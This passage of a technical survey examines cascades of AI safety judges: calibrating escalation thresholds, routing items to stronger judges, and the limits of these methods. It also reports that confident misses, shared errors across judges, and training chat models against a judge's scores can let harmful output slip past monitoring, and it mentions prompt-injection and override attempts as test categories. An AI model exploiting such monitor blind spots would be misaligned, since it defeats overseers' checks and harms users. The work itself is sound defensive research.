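Li and colleagues recommend using about 100 labelled items from each workload, applying the lower-bound rule and doing a final check on separate items. Their results support this for preference tasks with a tolerance of two points. But the lower-bound rule is too optimistic when the cascade and the stronger judge never differ on the labelled items. Then s is zero and the rule has no margin, so a threshold would pass with 10 labels as easily as with 100. Even with 100 items, there is about a 5% chance of seeing no losses if the true loss rate is 3%. By an exact calculation, the operator would need 149 items without a loss to be 95% confident that the stronger judge would correct at most 2% of the cascade's verdicts. They would need more to allow for comparing several thresholds, as Learn-then-Test does.

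For moderation, overall accuracy would again be the wrong target, because a cascade that passed every harmful exchange would stay within the two-point tolerance. The operator should apply the rule separately to harmful and harmless exchanges. Moderation also needs many more labels because harm is rare. At the example service's base rate of 0.2%, people would have to label about 74,500 random exchanges to find 149 harmful ones. For harmless exchanges, a two-point tolerance is far too lenient, since it would allow about 20,000 additional false alarms per million exchanges.

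Both rules compare the cascade only with its own stronger judge. If that judge misses a tenth of harmful exchanges, a cascade that performs just as well can also miss a tenth. *Trust or Escalate*, by Jung, Brahman and Choi (2025), instead offers a guarantee on how often a cascade of language-model judges agrees with people. This is closer to what a moderation team wants to know, but when nearly all the traffic is harmless, average agreement, like average accuracy, can be high even if the cascade misses many of the harmful exchanges.

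## Experiments that escalate the cases a stronger judge would correct

A cascade that escalates by confidence sends the stronger judge the items that the first stage is most likely to get wrong, without considering whether the stronger judge would get them right. Escalating an item improves the verdict only if the first stage is wrong and the stronger judge is right. If both are right or both are wrong, the operator pays for a call that doesn't improve the verdict. If only the first stage is right, the call turns a correct verdict into an error.

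On JudgeBench, Jev got 75 of the 350 pairs wrong. Li and colleagues report that GPT-6 corrected 60 of these errors and repeated the other 15. GPT-6 also got 9 pairs wrong that Jev had judged correctly. A perfect router would send GPT-6 only the 60 pairs it corrects, 17% of the total, and reach 95.7% accuracy. The cascade with a confidence threshold of 0.9 sent GPT-6 65% of the held-out pairs and reached 92.2% accuracy. A real router can't know in advance which pairs GPT-6 will correct, but several research groups have trained models to predict this.

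### The gain from a second judge

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derived the best possible rule for a cascade of two classifiers. Let r₁ be the probability that the first classifier is right about an item, r₂ the probability that the second is right, and c the cost of a call, measured in the same units as the cost of an error. The cascade should escalate the item when

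r₂ − r₁ > c

Escalation by confidence uses only r₁. Suppose the first stage is 55% likely to be right about an ambiguous insult and the stronger judge is 60% likely. For a coded request for drugs, the figures are 80% and 98%. Escalation raises the chance of a correct decision by 5 percentage points for the insult and 18 for the drug request. A confidence threshold escalates the insult first because its r₁ is lower. With c = 0.1, the best rule escalates only the drug request, because only its gain exceeds c.

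Confidence is good enough for choosing which items to escalate when r₂ is the same for every item, because ranking items by r₁ or by the difference between r₁ and r₂ then gives the same order. Chow's rule covers the simplest case, in which the reviewer is always right. Jitkrittum and colleagues identify three situations in which the two orders can differ: the second classifier is a specialist, the labels are noisy, or the live data differ from the training data.

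One experiment tested the specialist case on photographs, using a small general classifier followed by a larger one trained on every available dog picture and few others. Escalation by confidence wasted calls to the larger classifier on pictures of other things, which it judged badly. Rules that accounted for this weakness escalated mainly dogs and were more accurate. When the larger classifier had trained on all the pictures, these rules gained little. A moderation team is in the specialist case if its stronger judge knows one language or one type of harm much better than the rest. Its labels are also noisy wherever people disagree about what counts as harmful, and a stronger judge can't reliably match a label that another annotator would have reversed.

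Very difficult items may also be poor candidates for escalation. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) argue in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* that escalation helps most on questions of medium difficulty, because a small model already handles the easy ones and both models fail on the hardest. Their evidence for this is thin. On a set of school mathematics problems, the number of steps in the solution barely predicted whether the large model would correct the small one (an AUROC of 0.522), and a version of the measure that allowed for a peak at medium difficulty did no better (0.499).

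A router needs more information than the first stage's score. Jitkrittum and colleagues trained small networks to predict the gain from escalating, using the first classifier's output probabilities as input. That works when the classifier distinguishes a hundred kinds of object, but a yes/no safety classifier provides only one independent probability, p. A network given only p can learn which scores are worth escalating, but it can't distinguish a harmful exchange that scored 0.02 from the thousands of harmless exchanges with the same score.

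Sampling the small model's answer repeatedly would give the operator more information, but the operator would have to do it for every item. Pishehvar and colleagues calculate that with ten samples per item and 30% of items escalated, the cascade saves money only if the large model costs more than 14.3 times as much per answer as the small model. Internal activations are a much cheaper source of information.

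### Ranking a batch by uncertainty

McKenzie and colleagues built the cascade that later work on this problem uses as its baseline. Their probe detects high-stakes interactions, in which a model's output could have serious consequences. These include requests for medical or investment advice and for help with a crime. The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write about 8,000 training examples and label six existing data sets for testing. They discarded the cases GPT-4o labelled ambiguous and balanced the test sets.

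Their preferred probe learns two directions in the space of activations. For each token's activation vector x_t, one direction (θ_q) determines how much weight the token gets, and the other (θ_v) determines how strongly it indicates high stakes:

p = σ( Σ a_t × (θ_v · x_t) ), with a_t = e^(θ_q · x_t) / Σ e^(θ_q · x_j)

Here σ is the sigmoid function. In one example, the probe put most of the weight on the words "research" and "purposes" and missed a request about a signal jammer.

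The cascade ranks each batch of items by the probe's score and sends the k% closest to the median to a larger language model. With 100 items and a quota of 20%, the items ranked from about 41st to 60th go to the larger model. Each of these items gets the average of the two models' scores, so 0.30 from the probe and 0.90 from the larger model give 0.60. The researchers also tried sending the items with the highest or lowest scores, taking the higher of the two models' scores, and using only the larger model's score. Sending the middle of the ranking and averaging the scores worked most consistently.

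For most of the larger models, the cascade had a higher AUROC than either stage alone. A cascade that sent only 40% of the items to a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B matched that model's performance on all of them. Even a fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, which performed worse than the probe, improved the result when combined with it, so the two must make different mistakes. But without fine-tuning, the same model made the cascade much worse than the probe alone. The largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, performed best when it judged every item, and the cascade came close with a fraction of the compute.

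With a fixed quota, the cascade can't decide about an item until it has processed the rest of the batch, although an operator could estimate the median from recent traffic. It also uses the full quota whether or not the calls help. Later cascades measure uncertainty better but don't take the second judge into account. For example, *D²-Monitor* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) monitors language models that refine a whole text over many steps, and escalates when a probe comes close to its decision boundary at many of those steps.

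### A trained router between two guard models

In *SafeRoute*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a router to predict when a large guard model would correct a small one. The small model was Llama Guard 3 1B, and the large one was either Llama Guard 3 8B or Granite Guardian 3 8B. They ran both models on labelled training data from WildGuardMix and gave each item a routing label of 1 if the small model was wrong and the large one right, and 0 otherwise. One item labelled 1 contains a request for the quickest way to dispose of a body in the video game *Hitman*. The small model flagged the exchange as harmful, and the large model passed it.

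Few items get a routing label of 1. The large Llama Guard corrected the small one on 86 (5.09%) of the 1,689 test exchanges in WildGuardMix. The small model's F1 for detecting harm was 67.0% and the large model's was 70.5%. A perfect router that escalated only those 86 exchanges would reach 81.0%. To give the router more examples, Lee and colleagues added seven paraphrases of each training item and balanced the two routing labels during training.

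The router is a small neural network that takes as input the small guard model's final activations at the last token. If its output exceeds a threshold, the large model judges the item. The baseline escalates an item when the entropy of the small model's verdict exceeds 0.5 bits, which corresponds to a confidence below about 0.89. The table gives the F1 score for identifying items with a routing label of 1.

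| Test set | Llama Guard 8B: router | Entropy | Granite Guardian 8B: router | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix, prompts | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| WildGuardMix, exchanges | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| ToxicChat | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| XSTest | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| HarmBench | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| OpenAI moderation set | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.36 |

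Only the WildGuardMix rows come from the same source as the training data. The router also beat the baseline on three of the four unfamiliar sets, but did worse on OpenAI's moderation set with both large models. With Llama Guard 8B, the cascade detected harm about as well as the large model alone and added less delay than any entropy method. With Granite Guardian, the router was faster on HarmBench and the OpenAI set, but some entropy methods improved harm detection slightly more.

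The comparison probably overstates the router's advantage, because the baseline used a fixed threshold of 0.5 bits. When the researchers applied temperature scaling to the small model, the baseline's average F1 with Llama Guard 8B fell from 0.35 to 0.17. Temperature scaling doesn't change which items are most uncertain, so the whole drop came from where the fixed threshold fell on the new scale. A threshold tuned on labelled data might have narrowed the gap between the baseline and the router.

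SafeRoute's router depends heavily on the small model's activations. It overfitted severely when it used features from ModernBERT, a separate text encoder, instead. Jitkrittum and colleagues also saw overfitting in a learned rule, although their network had only two small hidden layers. Adding the large guard model's activations made SafeRoute's router more accurate, but computing them took so long that the cascade became slower than running the large model on every input.

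The routing labels also don't distinguish harmless escalations from harmful ones. An item gets a 0 when both models are right, when both are wrong, and when the large model would replace a correct verdict with a wrong one. Escalating does no harm in the first two cases but causes an error in the third.

### Delegation value

*Calibrate-Then-Delegate* replaces the yes/no routing label with a number. Pona and colleagues define the delegation value of an item as

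v = P_judge(correct label) − P_probe(correct label)

Suppose the probe scores an item at 0.30 and the stronger judge scores it at 0.90. If the item is harmful, v is 0.90 − 0.30 = +0.60. If it is harmless, v is 0.10 − 0.70 = −0.60. Jitkrittum and colleagues had already used the same difference as a training target. The cascade has to predict v because calculating it requires the correct label and a call to the stronger judge that the operator is trying to avoid. The procedure has five steps.

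1. Train a safety probe on the monitored model's activations. Pona and colleagues used a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, and McKenzie and colleagues' synthetic examples.
2. Run the probe and the stronger judge on a separate labelled set, here 1,380 items, and calculate v for each.
3. Train a second probe on the same activations to predict v. Its output is d.
4. Try 100 thresholds for d on some of the calibration data, and discard any that another threshold beats on both escalation rate and performance. If one threshold escalates 35% of items with 80% accuracy and another escalates 60% with 79%, the second is discarded.
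5. Test the remaining thresholds with Learn-then-Test on the rest of the calibration data. The operator can set a limit on escalations and choose the certified threshold with the best performance, or set a limit on errors and choose the one with the fewest escalations.

In live use, the cascade compares d with the chosen threshold as each item arrives. If d is higher, the cascade escalates the item to the judge and replaces the probe's score with the judge's.

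Pona and colleagues illustrate the method with two items from a batch of 128, with Gemma 3 27B as the stronger judge and escalations limited to 20%. One is a wrist scan report that describes cysts and a partly torn ligament. In the other, a user asks how to damage someone's car and the assistant explains how to puncture a tyre.

| | Wrist scan | Damaging a car |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Low-stakes | High-stakes |
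| Probe's score | 0.051 | About 0 |
| Judge's score | About 1 | About 1 |
| Delegation value | −0.95 | +1.00 |
| Rank by uncertainty | 24th of 128 | 100th of 128 |
| Sent by a 20% quota (25 items) | Yes | No |
| Predicted delegation value, d | −0.66 | Above 0.39 |
| Sent by a threshold of 0.39 on d | No | Yes |

The wrist scan's value is the judge's probability for "low-stakes", about 0, minus the probe's, 0.949. Ranking by uncertainty escalated the scan, which would have replaced the probe's correct verdict with the judge's wrong one. The probe was confident but wrong about the car conversation, so ranking by uncertainty did not escalate it, but the second probe correctly predicted that the judge would disagree and be right.

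The car conversation supports delegation value more strongly than the wrist scan does. The scan's probe score of 0.051 is a confidence of 0.949, so an ordinary confidence threshold of 0.9 would have kept it too. The scan ranked 24th only because the baseline measures closeness to the median, and about 40% of the batch must have scored even lower. Its label is also debatable, since GPT-4o rated the report low-stakes, Gemma rated it high-stakes, and a person might agree with either. The second probe learns to predict when the judge will match GPT-4o's labels, which is useful only if those labels are right.

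### Fixed quotas and calibrated thresholds

Pona and colleagues tested the method on four of McKenzie and colleagues' data sets: conversations about harm, clinical notes, doctor-patient dialogues, and tasks that use software tools. With escalations limited to 35%, it beat the uncertainty ranking by 4.0 AUROC points and 2.8 accuracy points.

Nearly all of this gain came from the predicted delegation value. With a fixed quota instead of a calibrated threshold, it still beat the uncertainty ranking by 3.8 AUROC points and 2.8 accuracy points. The calibrated threshold matters more when the second judge is poor.

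To test this, they used Llama 3.2 1B as the judge, which performed worse than the probe. At the 35% limit, the method's advantage over the uncertainty ranking grew to 4.4 AUROC points and 6.6 accuracy points. When they raised the limit to 80%, the method still escalated only about 35% of items, because step 4 had discarded the thresholds that escalated more without improving the results. A fixed quota would have used 800 calls per 1,000 items instead of about 350, with worse results. A calibrated threshold on uncertainty also stopped escalating before it reached the limit, but it performed worse over most of the range.

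Fixed quotas are especially harmful if the judge's score overwrites the probe's. With a quota of 100%, the weak judge's score replaces the better probe's on every item, however well the cascade ranks them. Averaging the two scores halves the change in the probability of the correct label, from v to v/2. This limits the damage but also halves the improvements, and the operator still pays for every call.

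Averaging is particularly weak against confident misses. If the cascade had escalated the car conversation, averaging the two scores would have given about 0.50, an undecided result, while overwriting would have given about 1. The wrist scan would have averaged 0.53, so the error would have remained at a threshold of 0.5. Averaging makes sense when the cascade can't predict which calls to the stronger judge will help and the two judges make different mistakes, but overwriting is better when it can. Pona and colleagues compared both ranking methods under both rules, and ranking by delegation value kept its advantage at low and moderate escalation rates.

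They also tested a yes/no target like SafeRoute's. With the strong judge and a quota of 50%, predicting the continuous value gave an AUROC of 0.897, compared with 0.885 for the yes/no target. With the weak judge, predicting the continuous value gave 0.851 compared with 0.825, and accuracy was 3.8 points higher. A weak judge changes more correct verdicts to wrong ones, and the yes/no target gives those cases the same label as calls to the judge that do no harm.

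### The price of an accuracy guarantee

An operator may prefer to guarantee a level of accuracy and escalate as few cases as possible. Pona and colleagues required at least 80% accuracy from the cascade with the strong judge, and accepted a 10% risk of missing that target. They compared Learn-then-Test with a naive method that accepted any threshold with an observed error rate of at most 20%. They tested both methods on the same data, split at random 500 times.

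| | Learn-then-Test | Naive selection |
|---|---|---|
| Trials that returned a policy | 66.0% | 99.2% |
| Trials in which the policy missed the target | 5.6% | 43.6% |
| Average share of items escalated | 45.2% | 20.8% |
| Average accuracy | 82.3% | 80.3% |

The bottom two rows cover only the trials that returned a policy. Naive selection often failed, for the same reason as the point rule that Li and colleagues tested. Learn-then-Test kept the failure rate below the 10% limit, but it more than doubled the number of calls to the stronger judge and returned no policy in a third of the trials.

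Much of the extra escalation is due to the small sample, about 555 items, available for the test in step 5. Showing with 90% confidence that the true error rate is at most 20% requires no more than 98 errors on 555 items, or an observed accuracy of at least 82.3%. The cascade had to escalate more items to reach that accuracy, and on some splits no threshold reached it. With more labelled items, the required accuracy would be closer to 80%. If no threshold passes, the operator has to collect more labels, find a better judge or accept a lower target.

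### Limits of predicting the gain

The second probe's predictions are far from accurate. Their rank correlation with true delegation value was 0.33 for the strong judge and 0.57 for the weak one. They still produced better results than the uncertainty ranking, because a router only has to find enough of the valuable calls to use its budget well.

Some of the benefit could come from recognising what kind of text an item is. Pishehvar and colleagues recommend checking every escalation signal against a simple rule that uses only the question. In one of their tests, a rule that counted digits and operations in arithmetic problems predicted the small model's errors as well as their sampling method did. For delegation value, the equivalent check is a rule that uses only the item's data set. The table shows the average delegation value in each data set at a 20% limit on escalations.

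| Data set | Strong judge: all items | Sent by delegation value | Sent by uncertainty | Weak judge: all items | Sent by delegation value | Sent by uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about harm | +0.24 | +0.47 | +0.49 | −0.15 | +0.23 | +0.14 |
| Clinical notes | +0.10 | +0.38 | +0.12 | −0.18 | +0.06 | −0.23 |
| Doctor–patient dialogues | +0.14 | +0.25 | +0.33 | −0.29 | +0.11 | −0.05 |
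| Tool use | +0.09 | +0.30 | +0.16 | −0.10 | +0.23 | +0.07 |

With the strong judge, the uncertainty ranking selected slightly better items among the conversations about harm than the delegation-value method did, but it sent the judge only 11% of those conversations. It sent 35% of the tool-use items, where the judge helped least. The delegation-value method sent 32% of the conversations about harm and 8% of the tool-use items.

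A rough calculation from these averages and the sizes of the data sets shows how much the choice of data set matters. Per 1,000 items, the uncertainty ranking made about 199 calls with a total delegation value of 43. Sending 199 randomly chosen conversations about harm would have achieved 47. The delegation-value method achieved 68 with about 166 calls, so it must also have found valuable items within the data sets. The results with the weak judge support this, because the average value was negative in every data set but positive for the items the method sent.

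The second probe also had an advantage over the uncertainty ranking because Pona and colleagues trained it on 1,380 labelled items from the same sources as the test items, while they trained the safety probe only on synthetic text. An operator with that many labels could use them to improve the safety probe instead. When McKenzie and colleagues did this, just 32 labelled examples from the intended traffic made a significant difference, and with more examples their probes outperformed the best language-model monitor. The fairest test of delegation value would compare it with an uncertainty ranking from a safety probe retrained on the same labels.

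Balanced test sets are a more serious problem, because delegation value depends on the base rate. Suppose the judge raises the score from 0.05 to 0.95 for one type of item, and 80% of these items are harmful in balanced data. Their average delegation value is 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.9 = +0.54, so the router learns to escalate them. In the example service, where 0.2% of exchanges are harmful, only about 0.8% of these items would be harmful and their average value would be −0.89. The router would still escalate them, and the judge would raise about 125 false alarms for each harmful exchange it caught. That is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 125 times as bad as a false alarm.

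Training the router on a random sample of live traffic could leave it with few examples of corrected misses. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier in the example service makes 9,180 errors, and 8,590 of them are false alarms. If the stronger judge corrects the same share of both kinds of error, 94% of the valuable calls in the training data would be corrected false alarms. The operator could add more harmful items to the training data, and multiply v by the cost of a miss for harmful items and by the cost of a false alarm for harmless ones. Neither SafeRoute nor *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* includes these costs in its training target.

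Both methods also take more work to maintain than a confidence threshold. Every training item needs a correct label and a verdict from each judge, so the operator has to pay to run the stronger judge on the whole training set. If a vendor updates either judge, the old routing labels or delegation values may no longer be correct, and the operator has to run the updated judge on the training set, retrain the router and recalibrate its threshold. With escalation by confidence, the operator only has to recalibrate the threshold.

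## Errors made with high confidence, and what training pressure does to them

When the first-stage classifier confidently scores a harmful item as safe, the item falls outside the review band and never reaches the stronger judge. The share of harmful items missed this way therefore limits the recall of the whole cascade, however good the stronger judge is.

Lee and colleagues measured this share for Jev on WildGuardTest, where 267 of the 1,609 responses have a human label of harmful. With a confidence threshold of 0.93, the cascade escalated 19.4% of the responses to a stronger judge. Jev confidently passed 30 of the harmful responses, or 11.2%, so the cascade's recall would be at most 88.8% even if the stronger judge were perfect. Jev raised no confident false alarms.

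The threshold met a reasonable standard, since it was the lowest value at which at least 95% of Jev's confident verdicts on 100 calibration items were correct. On the test responses, about 97.7% of the confident verdicts were correct. A judge can reach that figure and still miss one harmful response in nine, because most of its confident verdicts are about harmless responses.

None of the 1,342 harmless responses scored 0.93 or above. This is a good argument for blocking automatically at those scores, but the sample is too small to settle the matter. An operator can be 95% confident only that the false positive rate is at most 0.22%, which would still allow about 2,200 false alarms per million exchanges in the example service.

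### The cost of a wider band

Lee and colleagues' results show that two guard models also make confident misses, as Jev does. The table shows how many of the 267 harmful responses each classifier confidently passed when the cascade escalated the same share of each classifier's verdicts, starting with the least confident.

| Share escalated | Jev | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.4% | 30 (11.2%) | 29 (10.9%) | 33 (12.4%) |
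| 30% | 15 (5.6%) | 20 (7.5%) | 26 (9.7%) |
| 63% | 5 (1.9%) | – | – |

Widening Jev's band from 19.4% to 30% of responses sends about 170 more to the stronger judge. These include 15 confident misses that the narrower band left out, or one for every 11 extra calls. Widening the band again to 63% requires a threshold of 0.99 and sends about 530 more responses, only 10 of which are misses, or one for every 53 extra calls. One response in six is harmful in this test set, so each miss would take many more extra calls to reach in traffic where harm is rare. The last five misses scored 0.01 or less, and Jev's scores leave almost no room for a stricter threshold.

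The rate of confident errors also depends on the material. Jev made several times as many confident errors when the worse response in Li and colleagues' RM-Bench pairs was the more elaborate one. Its average confidence fell only from 0.88 to 0.85, so an operator watching that average would hardly have noticed the increase in errors.

### Attacks hidden by average accuracy

Confident misses can be concentrated in one kind of attack. *Evaluating System One Models for Agent Security Decisions* (Yixuan Liu, 2026) compared four decision-only judges (Jev, Laya, Decider and Bespoke Nimble) on detecting prompt injection (instructions hidden in the text a model processes), judging risky interactions and screening harmful requests. According to Lee and colleagues, Liu found that high average accuracy can hide whole groups of attacks that a judge confidently labels safe. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026)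 add in *DICE* that good calibration can hide them too, and that Liu recommends separately validating the wording of the question, the threshold and the resulting action.

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tests five decision-only judges on 250 prompts, of which 125 are harmless, 65 are attempts to extract a secret and 60 are attempts to override the model's instructions. A judge could miss 24 of the 60 override attempts (40%) and lose less than 10 percentage points of overall accuracy.

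*CT0* (2026) describes a fast computer-security classifier that assigned 464 labels to 116 tool calls by a coding agent and got 80.6% of them right. Of these calls, 37 required trusted input, but at a threshold of 0.5 the classifier recognised only 24% of the 37, with no false alarms on that label. Lowering the threshold to 0.20 raised recall, so some of the missed calls had scores between 0.20 and 0.5, and a review band covering that range could have caught them. An operator who looked only at the overall accuracy would have had no reason to try a different threshold for that label.

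### Other judges make the same mistakes

Lee and colleagues found that classifiers often miss the same responses, so a second classifier removes fewer confident misses than it would if its errors were independent of the first one's. Llama Guard 3 confidently missed 29 of the 267 harmful responses. If its errors were independent of Jev's, it would have missed about 3 of the 30 responses that Jev missed (30 × 29/267), but it missed 15. WildGuard missed 16 of the 30.

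If an operator ran Jev and Llama Guard 3 together and escalated every response on which either model had low confidence or the two disagreed, fifteen harmful responses would still pass. The same number pass when Jev works alone and escalates 30% of responses. The pair would escalate between 19% and 39%, plus the responses on which the two disagree with high confidence. Adding a second guard model of this kind may therefore catch no more harmful responses than escalating a wider band of Jev's scores.

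Generative models repeat the errors of decision-only judges even more often. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Jev and Perplexity's Decider with three inexpensive generative models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The judges marked essays, chat replies and dialogues against written criteria. The researchers took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets with graded scales and looked up the generative models' verdicts on the same items. Of these 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) matched Jev's wrong answer. For Decider's most confident errors, the figure was 218 of 252 (86.5%).

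Some repetition would occur anyway, because strict judges often give the same low grade. To account for this, Rao and Callison-Burch counted how often each generative model gave that wrong grade on other items with the same criterion and human label. By that baseline, about 50% of the verdicts should have matched Jev's errors and 48% Decider's. More capable, higher-priced models from the same three companies did not help much, repeating 94.8% of Jev's confident errors and 79.8% of Decider's.

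None of these tasks is moderation, and shared marking habits can affect scores on a graded scale more than yes/no verdicts. The effect was smaller on HealthBench, where judges decide whether a chatbot's reply to a health question meets each criterion. The generative models repeated 44.4% of Decider's confident errors on that benchmark, compared with an expected 24.8%.

Shared errors limit how much a cascade can improve accuracy, because it can beat its stronger judge only where its two judges make different mistakes. When the researchers chose thresholds on half of the data and tested them on the other half, cascades that began with Jev were less accurate than the best single judge on six of nine sets, and the largest gain was 1.5 points. But on seven of the nine sets, a cascade matched the best generative judge at less than half the cost.

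Escalation can't correct an error that the stronger judge repeats. For those items, the operator needs a different kind of check, such as review by a person or a model with access to other information.

### The share and the amount of harm that passes

The tests above use fixed sets of responses, but developers also use safety judges to train chat models by reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to each prompt, the judge scores them, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. If the judge confidently passes some kinds of harmful response, training might make the model produce more of them.

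Lee and colleagues tested this on two small chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each training run had 300 steps, with 32 prompts per step and 8 responses per prompt. Harmful prompts made up 40% of the pool, and a response to one of these earned a reward of 1 − p, where p was Jev's score. Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b also labelled the responses for measurement, but their labels did not affect the reward.

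The researchers tracked two quantities on the harmful prompts. The share is the proportion of harmful responses that the judge confidently passes. The amount is the number of confidently passed harmful responses divided by all responses to harmful prompts. The two are related by

amount = proportion of responses that are harmful × share

In one Llama run, the proportion of harmful responses fell from 10.3% in the first 50 steps to 3.0% in the second half of training, while the share of harmful responses that were confident misses rose from 14.3% to 18.1%. Per 10,000 responses, harmful responses fell from about 1,030 to 300, and confident misses from 148 to 54. The share rose because confident misses fell by 64% while other harmful responses fell by 72%. Fewer harmful responses passed the judge than before, though the share alone would suggest that the model was learning to get past it.

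The table shows this run and five others on Llama, with Qwen3Guard's labels deciding which responses count as harmful.

| Reward | Run | Responses that are harmful | Share that passes | Amount that passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability | 1 | 10.3% → 3.0% | 14.3% → 18.1% | 1.48% → 0.54% |
| Jev's probability | 2 | 13.9% → 4.0% | 12.5% → 32.1% | 1.74% → 1.30% |
| Jev's yes/no verdict | 1 | 17.1% → 16.5% | 14.1% → 23.9% | 2.41% → 3.93% |
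| Jev's yes/no verdict | 2 | 19.5% → 12.4% | 10.3% → 30.2% | 2.00% → 3.74% |
| WildGuard's probability | 1 | 8.8% → 0.4% | 3.1% → 55.2% | 0.27% → 0.21% |
| WildGuard's probability | 2 | 10.1% → 0.6% | 1.5% → 33.0% | 0.16% → 0.21% |

The amount fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, on both chat models, and the 95% interval for the change excluded zero in seven of them. By gpt-oss's labels, it fell in 10 of the 11. The trained models also resisted attacks better. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the attack success rate for Llama fell from 28.7% to 4.0% in one of the two main runs and to 15.3% in the other.

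The WildGuard runs show why a single reference judge is not enough. By Qwen3Guard's labels, the rate of high-confidence errors barely changed. By gpt-oss's labels, it rose from 0.95% to 2.01% in one run, a significant increase, and from 1.18% to 1.54% in the other. Most of this rise came from one type of response, and Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such responses from late in training as unsafe. Scores on StrongREJECT, another test of compliance with harmful requests, ended higher than before training in both runs. This suggests that gpt-oss's labels were more accurate, but nobody has checked these responses by hand.

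### Training on a yes/no verdict

When Lee and colleagues kept Jev as the judge but rounded its score to a yes/no reward, the amount of harm that passed rose significantly in both runs, by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points. HarmBench would not have revealed the problem, because the attack success rate there still fell, to about 16% in each run.

The way the rewards are calculated may explain this. Under the probability reward, a harmful response that scores 0.05 earns 0.95 and a refusal that scores 0.01 earns 0.99. The training method compares the eight responses to each prompt, so even this small difference pushes the model towards refusing. Under the yes/no reward, both responses earn 1, so the model isn't pushed towards either. All eight responses to a harmful prompt earned the same reward in 92% of groups under the yes/no reward, compared with 70% to 75% under the probability reward. The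 model learned nothing from those groups.

The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Yes/no verdicts from another judge, gpt-4o-mini, also raised the amount in both Llama runs, though not significantly, but it fell on Qwen. The researchers did not train Qwen on Jev's yes/no verdicts. On Llama, the increase under Jev's verdicts was concentrated in medical and mental-health prompts, at 5.2 and 6.7 points, compared with about 1 point elsewhere. The researchers noticed this pattern only after the runs, and gpt-oss's labels showed no significant change on those prompts.

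Adding a stronger judge during training did not solve the problem either. In another set of runs, gpt-4o-mini judged the responses in Jev's review band. On Llama, it caught 62% to 72% of the harmful responses it received, but the amount of harm that Jev confidently passed still rose slightly in both runs. The trained models also refused 50% and 39% of the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, compared with 26% and 16% after training on Jev's probability alone.

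### Metrics that stay flat while the true error moves

A team will find almost no missed harm if it measures it with the same judge that decides what passes. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, measured how wrong such an estimate can be. They used school mathematics problems because each has a known answer that they could hide from the judge.

A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered the problems, and gpt-4o-mini accepted or rejected each answer. A larger model replaced the rejected answers, and the researchers trained the small model on the replacements. Based on gpt-4o-mini's verdicts, the estimated error rate of the delivered answers stayed at about 3% through every round of training, while the true rate started at 14% and reached 32%. None of the system's own figures showed that training had made the small model worse.

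If a share q of the small model's answers is wrong and the judge accepts a share β of those wrong answers, then a share q × β of all answers are errors that reach the user unnoticed. Neither q nor β can be calculated from the judge's verdicts. Rajput and colleagues found that β rises as the answering model improves. With the same judge, β was 0.12 for a 0.5-billion-parameter model and 0.55 for a 14-billion-parameter model, because better models make more convincing mistakes. The rising share in Lee and colleagues' runs follows a similar pattern, with obvious harm disappearing first.

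A stronger judge reduced β on harder problems from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.09. But GPT-4.1, one of the two strong judges, rejected 46% of the answers although only 39% were wrong, so the cascade lost much of its cost advantage.

The training result comes from a single run, and unlike moderation, mathematics has answers that nobody disputes. However, the gap between 3% and 14% doesn't depend on how that run turned out, because it existed before the training began to do damage. A moderation team has the same problem whenever it estimates missed harm with its own classifier.

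### What people found among the confident misses

In Lee and colleagues' human audit, two people labelled 200 responses from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs that used Jev's probability as the reward. The most informative group was the 60 responses that Jev confidently passed but Qwen3Guard labelled "unsafe" or "controversial". The final human label was harmful for 8 of these (13.3%, 95% interval 5.0% to 23.3%), so reference judges overstated the number of confident misses by a factor of seven to nine.

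People also found harm that neither classifier had flagged. Of the 98 responses that both passed, they judged 2 harmful, or about 0.1% of this very large group after weighting for the many refusals in the full pool. Responses that Qwen3Guard labelled unsafe and Jev passed made up about 1% of responses to harmful prompts late in these runs. People judged 2 of the 18 sampled to be harmful, which is about 0.1% of all responses. The two groups may therefore contain similar amounts of harm, although each estimate depends on two responses.

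The 13.3% also depends on whose label is used when the two annotators disagree. They agreed on about 85% of the responses, but each labelled most of them harmless, so chance alone would have produced agreement on about 81%. Cohen's kappa was only 0.21, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The final label followed one designated annotator when the two disagreed, and different rules for settling disagreements give very different results for the 60 flagged passes.

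| Rule for calling a response harmful | Harmful responses | Share of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Both annotators say so | 0 | 0% |
| Designated annotator decides | 8 | 13.3% |
| Either annotator says so | 20 | 33.3% |

Jev confidently passed ten responses that were harmful according to the final label, and stronger judges mostly passed them too. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught one, the same one, and gpt-4o-mini, the judge used for escalation, caught none. The same judges did much better inside the review band. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 8 of the 9 harmful responses there and gpt-4o-mini caught 7, though they also flagged 26% and 58% of the harmless ones, respectively.

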